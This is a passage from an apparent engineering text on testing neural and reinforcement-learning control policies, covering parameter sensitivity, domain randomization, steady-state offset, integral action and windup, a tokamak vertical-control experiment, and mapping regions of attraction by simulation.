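Xu and Tran studied the closed-loop sensitivities of their two pendulum-balancing policies to find out why the one trained on a detailed model worked on the hardware and the one trained on a simple model did not. The simple model was linear and left out cart friction, hinge friction, and the motor's inertia. These omissions differ in importance. With the study's parameter values, cart friction provides about 40 percent of the cart's damping, while the motor's inertia is equivalent to adding only about 0.13 kg to the 0.94 kg cart.

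Xu and Tran then simulated both policies on the detailed model and ranked its 12 parameters by their influence on the motion. Some of the ranks, with 1 the most influential, were:

| Parameter | Policy from the detailed model | Policy from the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum length | 1 | 6 |
| Gravity | 2 | 1 |
| Motor's back-voltage constant | 5 | 2 |
| Cart friction | 9 | 5 |
| Hinge friction | 11 | 12 |

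They suggest that cart friction was one of the main reasons for the failures. The friction value came from experiments and may have been inaccurate, and the policy trained on the simple model was more sensitive to it. In simulation, however, that policy also balanced the detailed model, which includes friction, although the cart moved slightly beyond its 0.2 m limit. Leaving friction out of training therefore doesn't fully explain the laboratory failures. An error in the measured friction, or something absent from both models, such as sensor noise, probably contributed. The ranks don't show how large each effect was.

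The study found that a fast method of calculating derivatives gave wrong sensitivities with the ReLU policies, whose slopes change abruptly. This problem affects many neural policies. The method adds a tiny imaginary number to a parameter and reads the derivative from the imaginary part of the result, which works well for smooth systems. Automatic differentiation handles the slopes correctly on either side of an abrupt change. Comparing its results with runs that make small but finite parameter changes is a useful check.

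### Domain randomization as training

Domain randomization and parameter sweeps both run a policy on many simulated plants. Domain randomization draws new plant parameters for each training episode and adjusts the policy to perform well across them, while a sweep measures the policy's performance without changing it. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts domain randomization with the older scenario approach, which draws one set of plants at the start and keeps it. A policy trained on a fixed set can overfit to those plants, so even tests at parameter values between the sampled ones are informative.

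Training usually minimizes the average cost over the plants, as in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026), which computes a single linear controller for a sample of uncertain systems. A low average doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour on every plant. If one plant in a hundred oscillates badly during an episode of limited length, the other 99 may outweigh it in the average. A worst-case search is therefore particularly useful after this kind of training.

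### Testing outside the training range

A sweep over the training range shows whether the policy learned to control the plants it was trained on. If training varied the heat-transfer coefficient by 20 percent either way, a good result within that range does not show what happens at 25 percent. Performance might decline gradually, or the loop might become unstable just outside the range, where training applied no penalty.

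According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomization should help when the real system falls within or near the variations used in training. The text recommends tests on parameter values, sensor conditions and delays that training did not include. Chen and colleagues' results support this caution. Across 220 changed conditions in simulation, policies trained with robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones when the changes were mildest, but 5.1 points higher when they were most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. When several kinds of change occurred together, the two strongest robust methods fell below half their normal scores.

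Widening the test range until the policy fails or the parameter reaches a physical limit is more informative than stopping at a fixed percentage beyond the training range, because no single percentage is right for every plant. The engineer can then compare the failure point with the real uncertainty in the parameter. If a bump test gives the tank's heater gain to within 20 percent, a policy that fails at 25 percent above nominal has almost no margin, while one that fails at 180 percent above has plenty. Twice the plausible error is a sensible minimum for a first test, both for single parameters and for combinations. The test should also include at least one effect absent from training, such as a valve lag, because changing parameter values does not change the model's equations.

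### The price in nominal performance

A policy that has to work on a wide range of plants usually performs less well on the nominal one. Suppose a proportional policy for the tank must have a gain margin of 2 on every plant in the range. If the heater gain is known to be 2 °C per percent, the policy's slope can be about 2.1 percent per degree, and a 6 °C drop in feed temperature leaves the tank 1.1 °C too cold. If the heater gain could be as high as 4, the slope must be halved, and the same drop leaves the nominal tank 1.9 °C too cold.

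A policy with memory can reduce this drawback by working out from recent measurements which plant it is controlling, but this does not always work well. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) trained a recurrent policy for a small consumer robot and mapped its performance over the plant's parameters. Domain randomization enlarged the area in which the policy worked, but it also increased the mismatch between simulation and reality near the nominal plant, because training put too much emphasis on easy plants. Adding a training constraint based on the range of proportional gains that worked on the real robot reduced this mismatch and made the robot more stable.

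Narrow randomization also did better in a follow-up to the pendulum study. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained policies to swing the hanging pendulum up to vertical. Their first policy switched the motor voltage so violently that it broke the cart's plastic wheels in less than two seconds. They then added a low-pass filter to the action and compared several amounts of randomization, increasing each range gradually during training:

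| Parameters randomized | Simulated swing-ups under strong disturbance | Swing-up on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 and 83 out of 100 in two comparisons | Failed |
| Three motor parameters, ±5% | 100 out of 100 | Worked |
| Those three and hinge friction, ±10% | 88 out of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | 88 out of 100 | Failed |

The successful policy differed from the others in both the number of parameters and the width of their ranges, and the campaign was small, so the result doesn't establish that 5 percent is the right range. Xu and Tran chose parameters with low to moderate influence to stay close to a model they already trusted. For a sweep, an engineer should instead include the most influential parameters.

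Better measurements can reduce the need for this compromise. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Another option is to adjust the policy after it reaches the plant, though the adjusted policy then needs a new sweep. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses process data to fine-tune a policy for a stirred reactor, because errors in the training model may have made the policy suboptimal.

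### Sweeps on process plants

A simulated fermentation shows how easily a test of fit can look like a test of robustness. Espinel-Ríos, Walser and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control*, trained policies to control an enzyme in bacteria that produce fatty acids. Too little of the enzyme slows production, while too much is toxic. Once an hour during a 25-hour batch, the policy adjusted a signal that controls how much enzyme the cells make. The simulator varied the starting conditions and two reaction parameters at random. The average final concentrations, in grams per litre, were:

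| Uncertainty | Constant signal | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 2.18 |
| 15% | 1.54 | 2.07 |
| 20% | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.38 | 1.93 |

The learned policies produced 35 to 41 percent more than the constant signal at every level of uncertainty. But each policy was tested at the level it was trained on, so the table doesn't show how a policy trained at 10 percent would perform at 25 percent. It also has no results for the 0 percent policy on the uncertain plants, which would show whether randomization helped. From the first row to the last, output fell by 15 percent under the learned policies and by 14 percent under the constant signal. Feedback therefore raised the average output without making it noticeably less sensitive to uncertainty. Individual batches also varied more under the learned policies, with a standard deviation at the highest level of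 0.45 grams per litre, compared with 0.30 under the constant signal.

Other process studies may test only a single wrong model. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) includes a stirred reactor in which substance A turns into B and back. The controller's model overestimates the forward rate constant by 10 percent and underestimates the reverse one by 5 percent, so their ratio, which determines the balance between A and B at a given temperature, is 16 percent too high. This combination is useful to test, but testing only one can't show how large the errors can get before performance begins to fail.

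Studies of water treatment often defer dealing with model error, even for conventional predictive control. The controller in *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) is given the true equations of the simulated plant, but not the incoming disturbances. *Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage* (2024) also assumes exact parameters, and it treats the lower-level control loops as fast enough to ignore. Sweeping that plant's parameters, for instance to simulate fouled pumps, would test the assumption that they are exact. Testing the assumption about the lower-level loops would require adding their response time to the simulator.

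## Steady-state offset and the lack of integral action

A loop can be stable on every plant in a parameter sweep and still hold many of those plants at the wrong value. Conventional controllers remove this lasting error, the offset, with integral action. A neural policy that computes its output from only the current measurement has no integral action, so it generally leaves an offset after a lasting change outside the loop.

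### One degree too cold

Suppose the tank's policy has a slope of 1.5 percent per degree and rests at 60 °C with 20 percent power. The feed then becomes 4 °C colder, and no sensor tells the policy. With the heater fixed, the liquid would end up 4 °C too cold. The policy adds 1.5 percent of power per degree of error, which is worth 3 °C of heating. If e is the final error, then e = 4 − 3e, so the tank settles at 59 °C and stays there for as long as the feed stays cold. In general,

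offset = d / (1 + K)

where d is the error the load would cause without control and K is the loop gain for slow changes. A steeper policy leaves less, but the tank becomes unstable at a slope of about 4.25 percent per degree, where the offset would still be 0.4 °C.

Other faults can look like offset on a chart. An unstable loop never settles, so it has no final error. In a slow loop, the error is still shrinking. If a PI controller keeps its kp of 0.95 but has a ki of only 0.01, the same cold feed at first leaves the tank about 1.4 °C too cold, and this error takes about 140 minutes to fall by 63 percent. In half an hour of data, the error would look permanent. A biased sensor, by contrast, hides a lasting error. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too high, a PI loop holds the reading at 60 °C and the liquid at 59 °C. No controller relying on that thermometer can correct this error, whereas a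 true offset is visible in the controller's own readings.

### The internal model principle

To stay at 60 °C, the tank needed 20 percent power before the feed became colder and needs 22 percent now. The temperature reading is the same in both cases, so the controller needs a memory that holds the extra 2 percent while the error is zero. The internal model principle generalizes this requirement. When the plant model is inexact, a controller can remove the error caused by a whole class of outside signals only if it contains a mechanism that can generate those signals. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard cases: an integrator for steps and an oscillator for a sine wave of fixed frequency.

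An integrator suits constant loads because it keeps its value when its input is zero. Fully cancelling a load that drifts at a steady rate takes two integrators in series, and *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) describes adding one more for each further degree of a polynomial signal. One integrator is usually enough for slow drift. If the feed cools by 1 °C an hour, the gentle PI settings leave the tank 0.06 °C too cold, while the error under the policy grows by 0.25 °C every hour.

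Giving the network past measurements and actions doesn't automatically give it the memory it needs to remove the offset. Once the loop has settled, the past temperatures are all equal, and so are the past actions. For zero offset at every load, the network must then repeat its last action exactly whenever the error is zero, whatever that action was. Suppose training only gets close to this, and each minute the policy keeps 95 percent of its departure from 20 percent power and adds 0.14 percentage points per degree of error. The 4 °C load then leaves an offset of 0.6 °C, or 0.14 °C if the policy keeps 99 percent. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) proves that a leaky integral, which loses a fixed fraction of its content at each step, reduces the offset without removing it, because at steady state the leaky integral equals the error. The paper is about steering language models, but the algebra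 holds for any linear loop.

Even a true integrator guarantees zero error only under certain conditions. For the controller in *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), the disturbance must settle to a constant, and the loop must converge to a point strictly inside its limits. The action must also be able to affect the measurement. In an example from *Stabilization Learning* (2026), a machine has to push a disk, and integral action cannot move the disk until the machine touches it.

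### How training hides the fault

Training penalizes error, so a policy trained on a simulator with fixed parameters learns the right steady action for each setpoint in that simulator. For the tank, it learns 20 percent at 60 °C and 27.5 percent at 75 °C, and a test in the same simulator shows no offset. If the real heater is 10 percent weaker, the tank settles at 58.9 °C instead of 60 °C, and at 73.5 °C instead of 75 °C. Randomizing the heater strength during training does not remove the offset for a policy without memory, because the policy still has only one action for each reading and therefore learns a compromise.

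A network trained to imitate a controller can also leave an offset, even if the original controller's action at the target is exactly right, because the network copies that action with a small error. *Constraints-Informed Neural-Laguerre Approximation of Nonlinear MPC with Application in Power Electronics* (2024) corrects this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the known steady-state action. The correction could push the plant past its limits, so the method applies it only near the target. The correction also requires knowing the steady-state action, which an unmeasured load changes.

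A nominal test can reveal little about a controller's robustness, as a recent benchmark shows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) trained policies with four common algorithms and compared them with a conventional controller that has integral action. In nominal tests on a linear reactor model and on two masses joined by a spring, all the policies had zero steady-state error to two decimal places. For the two-mass runs with disturbances and noise, the paper tabulates other error measures but not the steady-state error. On the two-mass plant, the policies tolerated gain increases of only 18 to 39 percent, while the conventional controller tolerated an increase by a factor of about 11.

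### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to compute the integral of the error outside the network and feed it in as an extra input. As with a PI controller, a loop that settles then has no offset. But the network has to respond strongly enough to this input. If training covered only loads that need 2 percent extra power, the network may not supply the 5 percent that a larger load needs. The integral then keeps growing, moving further outside the range the network was trained on.

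Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used a variant of this remedy for the TCV tokamak, a fusion device in Lausanne. Earlier policies had a marked bias in the plasma current, and the networks had no memory with which to integrate the error themselves. The team added the average current error since the start of the run to the network's inputs, because this average stays in a convenient numerical range. In one-second simulations with three training runs per version, this reduced the bias considerably but slightly increased the errors in plasma shape.

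An average works for a one-second pulse but would work poorly for the tank, because after 24 hours of operation, an error of 1 °C lasting ten minutes changes the average by only 0.007 °C. Under a lasting load, the average eventually approaches the error, as a leaky integral does, so some offset remains.

Alternatively, the policy can output changes to the action, which the software adds to the previous action. The heater power then stays constant only when the network outputs zero, but a trained network may not output exactly zero at zero error. If it adds 0.02 percent of power per minute at zero error and responds to a lasting error with a correction of 0.14 percent per minute per degree, the tank settles 0.14 °C too hot. This offset is the same for every load unless the network also reads the heater's current power. In that case, the network can learn to move the power back toward the usual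 20 percent, and the offset depends on the load again.

Evidence from robotics suggests that increments can also reduce performance. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) shows that when a policy issues several increments from one observation, the worst-case total error grows in proportion to the number of increments. In *EigenDEXplore* (2026), robot-hand policies that output increments matched those that output absolute commands under one training protocol but performed worse under another.

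Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, developed an early combination of direct and incremental action. Their network has two outputs for each actuator. One acts directly, the other feeds an integrator, and the plant receives the sum. They tested it on simulated voltage control in a power grid and current control in an electric motor. The scores below average the square root of the error, as a fraction of its limit, after the first part of each step, so lower is better:

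| Plant at steady state | Plain policy | Policy with integrator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Electric motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The policy with the integrator still did far worse than the PI controller on the motor. Its integrator accumulates a learned signal rather than the error itself, so nothing forces the error to zero. Weber and his coauthors had also tuned the training settings only on the grid problem. The table compares the best of 550 training runs for each method, and the median policy for the motor was slightly better without the integrator.

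A separate integrator beside the policy gives the strongest guarantee. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, compute the action as

u = κ(x, r) + k·ξ

where κ is the network, x the plant's state and r the setpoint. The sum of all past errors is ξ, and k is a fixed gain. A loop that settles has no offset, whatever the network's weights. The loop still has to be stable with the integrator included, which is a separate question from the policy's own stability. On the tank, a continuously acting policy with a slope of 4.2 percent per degree is just stable. Adding an integrator with the ordinary ki of 0.14 makes it unstable.

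The integrator and the network can also interfere with each other if both set the steady action. *Robust offset-free nonlinear model predictive control* (2022) avoids this in a controller that plans with a neural model. The controller passes on only the changes in the planner's output, so the planner's contribution fades to zero at rest and the integrator alone determines the final action. Some newer designs build a PID layer into the network.

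The fourth remedy changes the reward and leaves the policy's structure alone. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so removing the last bit of error barely improves the reward. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep its distance from the car in front. With the squared penalty, the final error was 0.27 m, which adds only about 0.06 to a total cost of 9.24 over a 600-step episode. Adding a penalty on accumulated error reduced the final error to 0.007 or 0.009 m, depending on how the penalty discounted the early part of the run. A penalty on the absolute error reduced it further, to 0.003 m, but made the acceleration jerky.

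The front car drove at constant speed and the test included no unmeasured load. A lasting headwind could bring back an offset, because the policy's only inputs were the spacing error, the speed difference and the car's acceleration. The reward made the policy more accurate in its simulator but did not give it a memory of past errors. The reward in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), which includes a bonus for errors below 0.05, does not add this memory either, but the policy there adjusts a PID controller that already has an integral.

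Tracey and colleagues found that a stricter reward may not reduce error on real hardware. A stricter penalty on plasma shape reduced the average shape error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 cm. On the tokamak, the policy trained this way had an error of 0.86 cm, compared with 0.70 cm for the policy trained with the ordinary reward. The comparison used one discharge for each policy. The plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range, and the error grew during the discharge.

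### Lost phase and windup

Integral action responds to past error, so it adds lag. At frequency ω, a controller with gains kp and ki lags by arctan(ki / (kp·ω)). Adding a ki of 0.14 to the tank policy with a slope of 1.5 adds 17 degrees of lag at the crossover frequency and slightly raises that frequency. The phase margin falls from 77 to 57 degrees and the delay margin from 4.8 to 3.3 minutes. These reductions are acceptable on the tank, but a loop with a slow analyser may not have enough margin to allow them.

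Dead time limits how fast the integral can act. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) derives the exact limit for a loop with a single lag and no dead time, again for language models. The integral gain Ki must satisfy

0 < b·Ki < 2(1 + γ) − 2b·Kp

where Kp is the proportional gain, b is the effect of one unit of action after one step, and γ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. For the tank with updates once a minute and a slope of 1.5, γ is 0.905 and b is 0.19, so the formula allows a Ki of up to 17 percent per degree per minute. With the real dead time of 2 minutes, the limit is 0.64. An engineer who tunes the integrator on a simulator without dead time could therefore choose a value many times too high.

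Windup occurs when the actuator cannot deliver the commanded output and the integral keeps growing. Suppose the tank's heater loses power for half an hour while the gentle PI controller keeps running. The liquid cools to about 22 °C, and the integral term rises to 104 percent extra power. When the supply returns, the heater stays at full power long after the liquid passes 60 °C. In the linear model, the temperature overshoots to more than 110 °C.

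The usual protection is to stop the integral from growing while the actuator is at a limit, or to pull it back toward a value the actuator can deliver. Weber and colleagues pull it back by reducing the integrator's content in proportion to how far the command exceeds the limit. If the integral is an input to the network, training should include the same protection, because otherwise the policy will receive different integral values on the plant than it did in training. The integral also needs a sensible starting value when the policy takes over from another controller. For the tank with a separate integrator, this is the value at which the integrator and the network together supply the heater's current power.

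### The EXL-50U experiment

The most detailed test of integral action with a learned policy comes from EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates. Its tall plasma is vertically unstable, so any displacement up or down grows exponentially unless a coil pushes the plasma back. Of 251 discharges in one series, 38 percent ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and vertical displacement caused 77 percent of those disruptions.

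Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy that reads the vertical displacement and sets the coil voltage. They trained it for 100,000 steps in a simulator reconstructed from one discharge, then kept its weights fixed in all later tests. For the version with integral action, they accumulated the position error outside the network. The paper describes feeding this integral to the policy as an extra input, adding a small correction to the policy's voltage, or both.

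They first tested the effect of the integral in simulation, on a plant reconstructed from a different discharge. Over 250 ms, the plasma had to move up by 50 mm, stay there and return. Every controller was tested with the same noise, 1 ms measurement delay and voltage limit. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which applies fixed optimal gains to the position and its rate of change. The main score is the integral of the size of the error multiplied by the time since the start, so later errors count more. The third column gives the constant error that would produce the same score.

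| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m s²) | Equivalent constant error | RMS coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 2.1 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 31 mm | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 2.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| Policy | 14.14 | 4.5 mm | 24.4 V |
| Policy with integral | 3.06 | 1.0 mm | 30.3 V |

Without integral action, the LQR controller held the plasma well away from its target and never kept it within 5 mm for 20 ms. The policy did much better but still had about twice the error of PID. Adding the integral cut the policy's error by 78 percent, to less than half that of PID, but increased its voltage use. Some of this improvement may come from following the ramps better rather than from removing a constant offset, because the score covers the whole movement.

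The team then ran the frozen policy, with the integral, on four reconstructed plants, including its training plant. The time-weighted error stayed between 2.01 and 3.06, and the position first settled to within 5 mm after 10 to 19 ms. The peak error varied much more, from 6 to 48 mm, and was largest on the training plant.

On the real tokamak, the learned controller took over during more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable throughout the controlled windows. For seven of these discharges, Xing and colleagues compared the error over 100 ms under the PID controller with the error over the next 100 ms under the learned controller. The mean absolute error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the learned controller used less voltage in every discharge. The paper is unclear about whether the controller used on the machine included the integral, so the evidence for the integral comes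 from simulation.

The windows were several times longer than the settling times in simulation, long enough to show a constant offset. But a plasma that sits 3 mm too high can have the same mean absolute error as one that swings around its target by a similar amount. The mean signed error would separate the two. The scored windows had a target of zero and no deliberate load step, and they were too short to show slow drift. PID always ran first, so changes in the plasma between the windows could have favored either controller.

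One discharge continued into a different operating condition. After the first 100 ms under the policy, the plasma current began to fall, and over the next 100 ms the plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more widely. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the plant changing while the policy stayed fixed, and they expect that integral compensation alone will not prevent it.

### Testing for offset

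A test for offset needs a load disturbance that the policy cannot measure. On the tank, the engineer can make the feed 4 °C colder or subtract 2 percent from the heater command after it leaves the policy. Both changes have the same steady effect, but the colder feed is the better test if the policy reads the heater's actual power, because that reading would show the subtraction. A setpoint step cannot replace this test, because the policy may have memorized the steady action for the new setpoint.

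The load then has to stay in place for several closed-loop time constants. The policy with a slope of 1.5 has a time constant of about 2.7 minutes, the time in which a deviation shrinks by 63 percent, so 15 minutes is enough. A loop with weak integral action may need hours. The engineer can check the hold time by comparing the average error over, for instance, the last ten minutes of the record with the average over the ten minutes before. If the error is still shrinking, the hold was too short.

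The tester should fix the tolerance before the test, for example an average signed error of at most 0.2 °C over the last ten minutes. The error must be averaged because noise can hide a small offset. If the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and successive readings are independent, 40 readings give the average to within about 0.1 °C at 95 percent confidence. On a live plant, the trial also needs abort rules.

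*Nonlinear MPC for Offset-Free Tracking of systems learned by GRU Neural Networks* (2021) contains a good example, on a simulated plant that controls acidity.

The paper tests a controller with integral action by applying three disturbances in turn, each for an hour: a constant error on the output, a change in one of the flows, and a constant error on the input. The two constant errors are each about 10 percent of the signal's range. The controller removed the offset every time.

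A neural policy needs testing at more than one operating point because its slope varies. The policy that leaves a 1 °C offset at 60 °C may have a slope of only 0.3 percent per degree at 45 °C, where the same load would leave 2.5 °C. Repeating the test at the highest and lowest setpoints in normal use, with loads in both directions, would reveal this variation. If the policy has integral action, one load should be large enough to drive the heater to a limit, so that removing the load shows whether the integral has wound up.

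## Regions of attraction estimated from trials

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its operating point. With a neural policy or a limited actuator, this region can have a boundary, so a loop with good margins and no offset at the operating point can still fail to recover from a large upset. The engineer needs to know how far the boundary is from the operating point.

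### Region of attraction, safe set and training data

Under the tank policy described earlier, the tank can rest at 60, 70.7 or 80 °C. The policy's region of attraction differs from three other ranges. For simplicity, we assume that the temperature is the whole state and that the liquid starts to decompose at 90 °C.

| Range | Meaning | On this tank |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Where the plant runs from day to day | 58 to 62 °C |
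| Training data | States the policy often met in training | 50 to 65 °C |
| Region of attraction | Starts that return to 60 °C | Below 70.7 °C |
| Safe set | States that cause no harm | Below 90 °C |

From 68 °C the tank returns to 60 °C, although the policy was trained little at that temperature. A start at 75 °C is safe, but the tank ends up at 80 °C instead of 60 °C. On other plants the training data can extend far beyond the region of attraction. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a neural controller to balance a pole on a cart. The region of attraction they found filled less than 1 percent of the training domain.

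A plant can pass through a harmful state on its way back to its operating point. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) therefore estimates a constrained region of attraction, which includes a starting state only if the run from it converges without breaking any limit. For a process plant, this set is usually more useful than the unconstrained region.

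Random disturbances require another change to the definition, because the plant may return from the same start in one run and not in the next. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) uses the set of starts from which the plant converges with at least a given probability. Its theory assumes that the disturbances vanish at the operating point. If noise persists there, the engineer has to check whether the plant stays inside a stated band instead of whether it converges, and run several trials from each start.

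### A plant that runs away

A plant with one state shows how a limited actuator creates an edge. Let x be the deviation from the operating point, x' its rate of change, and u an action that can only take values between −1 and 1:

x' = x + u

The policy computes −2x and clips the result to the actuator's range. Near the operating point this gives x' = −x, so small deviations die out. The linear margins are generous, since the loop stays stable with any gain factor above 0.5, or with up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag.

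Once x exceeds 0.5, the actuator is at its limit and x' = x − 1, so x still falls if it is below 1 but grows if it is above 1. The negative side is symmetric, so the region of attraction is |x| < 1. A test started at 0.5 passes, but if a disturbance pushes x to 1.1, x follows 1 + 0.1·e^t and exceeds 2 after 2.3 time units. No other policy could prevent this, because −1 is already the strongest action available.

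The edge of the region also moves when the plant differs from the model. If the true growth rate is 1.2 instead of 1, the saturated plant follows x' = 1.2x − 1 and the upper limit falls to about 0.83. A trial started at 0.9 then settles in the simulator but diverges on the plant. A constant load pushing x upward at a rate of 0.3 lowers the limit to 0.7. Delaying the action by 0.2 time units, a third of the delay margin, lowers it to 0.82, because x grows unopposed until the first action arrives. In all three cases the loop still settles from 0.5, so the original test would not reveal the change.

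### Mapping the region in a simulator

The engineer chooses a box of starting states that includes the largest plausible upset and spreads starting points across it. The simulator then runs the closed loop from each point with the policy's weights frozen.

Next, the engineer classifies every run by a rule fixed in advance. Malik and colleagues ran each of their systems from 50,000 starting points. They counted a run as returned once its error had stayed below a small tolerance for one time unit, and as failed once it broke a limit. They cautiously counted runs that had done neither after 30 or 40 time units as outside the region. *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (2021) notes that comparing the last points of long runs may work well when the plant settles to a fixed point. If the plant can also settle into an oscillation, a single final value may lie near the operating point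 by chance, so the rule must examine a whole stretch of the run.

If only the size of the region matters, the engineer needs only the fraction of randomly drawn starting points that return to equilibrium, which Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) use as the estimate in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*. If 800 of 1,000 starting points return, the estimate is 80 percent with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, regardless of how many state variables the plant has. But this fraction doesn't show where the failing starting points are.

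The engineer can locate the edge by binary search, as for a stability margin, between a starting state that returns and one that fails. For the scalar plant, a search between 0.5 and 1.1 begins with runs from 0.8 and 0.95, which return, and then 1.025, which fails. Ten runs narrow the edge to within 0.0006. With several state variables, the engineer repeats the search along many directions from the operating point, so 200 directions take about 2,000 runs. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) instead uses bisection to search a family of nested sets by size, and applies a statistical test to each set as a whole.

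The last step is to fit a set, such as an ellipsoid, to the results so that an operator or a program can check whether the current state lies inside it. A cautious fit shrinks the set until it contains no starting states from which a trial failed, so a few samples determine its size. When Malik and colleagues repeated the final check on a quadrotor with new random starting states, the share of the true region inside their estimate changed by up to 7 percentage points.

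### Errors in the map

Short runs can misplace the edge of the region of attraction, because a plant started near the edge takes a long time to converge or diverge. From 1.04, the scalar plant diverges but has only reached 1.8 after 3 time units, so a rule that passes any run still below 2 at that time would wrongly accept this start. A stricter rule can reject starts that converge. From 0.99, x takes almost 8 time units to fall below 0.01, so a rule that requires this within 6 time units would put the edge at 0.94 instead of 1. For this plant, starting ten times closer to the edge adds 2.3 time units to the run.

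**Thin and disconnected regions.** Both grid sampling and bisection can miss a narrow strip of failing starts that lies between the tested points. With two or more state variables, a region can curve so that a straight line leaves and re-enters it. If the policy acts continuously, the full region is connected, because every returning run traces a path inside it to the operating point, but a two-dimensional slice can still show islands. If the policy updates at intervals, the state jumps from one update to the next, so even the full region can have separate pieces.

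Schultz and colleagues tested how much numerical errors matter when the edge is extremely intricate. Their driven pendulum had four main long-run motions, with fractal edges between the corresponding regions. When they repeated 50 starts at different numerical precisions, some ended in a different motion, but the fractions of starts ending in each motion, estimated from 1,000 starts, mostly stayed within one standard error. In an artificial system whose regions interleave at every scale, the fractions changed by up to 50 percent. They recommend repeating the estimate at a lower precision and comparing the change with the sampling error. The numerical error can be small for less extreme systems. When Malik and colleagues reran 5,000 starts per system with a time step a quarter as long, the classification changed for at most 0.74 percent of them.

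**Hidden controller states.** The starting state includes every variable the controller stores. Suppose we add an integral term to the scalar plant's policy, and it changes at a rate of −0.5x. From x = 0.9 with this term at zero, the plant returns. If an earlier upset has raised the term to 1.5, the action at 0.9 is only −0.3, and x passes 1 after 0.2 time units. A map made only with the term starting at zero would still mark 0.9 as recoverable. Malik and colleagues include such a variable for their quadrotor, whose controller stores the current thrust.

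### The cost of a grid

A grid with ten points in each of six states needs a million runs, which take about 28 hours at ten runs a second. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) uses a grid of 50 by 50 points, or 2,500 in total, for plants with two states. The same resolution with six states would need more than 15 billion points.

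Controller states and dead time add variables to the grid. The heated tank has one thermometer, but with one-minute updates its state consists of the temperature, two past heater outputs and the integral, so a grid with ten points per variable requires 10,000 runs. A grid is infeasible for a recurrent network with 64 memory values. Most combinations of those values would never occur in operation, so it makes more sense to start trials from memory contents recorded during earlier runs.

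Random starts don't require a grid, but they can waste most of the runs. If the region fills less than 1 percent of the box, as with the cart and pole, on average fewer than ten of 1,000 random starts will return to equilibrium. Li and colleagues avoid this problem during training by starting with a small box. They simulate runs from their current estimate of the region and enlarge the box to include the farthest states that the returning runs pass through. An engineer can test a finished policy the same way.

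### When the plant cannot start from a chosen state

A simulation can start from any combination of temperatures, compositions and flows, but a real plant can start only from states it can reach through its own dynamics. In a distillation column, for example, each tray has a different composition, and an operator cannot set them independently. The starting states that best locate the boundary of the region of attraction are also dangerous to test, because the controller is close to losing control there.

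**Logged upsets.** Plant records contain unplanned upsets that can be used as trials. *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (van Kan, Jegminat and Donges, 2021) describes a method for doing this, developed for the climate. A program finds sudden jumps in the record, cuts the record into segments between jumps, and calculates the fraction of settled segments that ended at each resting state. The upsets must be large enough to sometimes push the system across the boundary of a region of attraction, and far enough apart for the system to settle in between.

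In simulated records, the method needed about 100 upsets for a rainforest model with one state and about 1,000 for an ocean model with five. If the heated tank has one large upset a month, collecting 100 would take more than eight years, and the policy and plant would have to stay the same throughout. Weak upsets bias the result. If the log contained only 2 °C upsets, the tank would return every time, and nobody could detect the edge at 70.7 °C from the data. An operator who takes over during the worst upsets also removes the most informative cases from the record.

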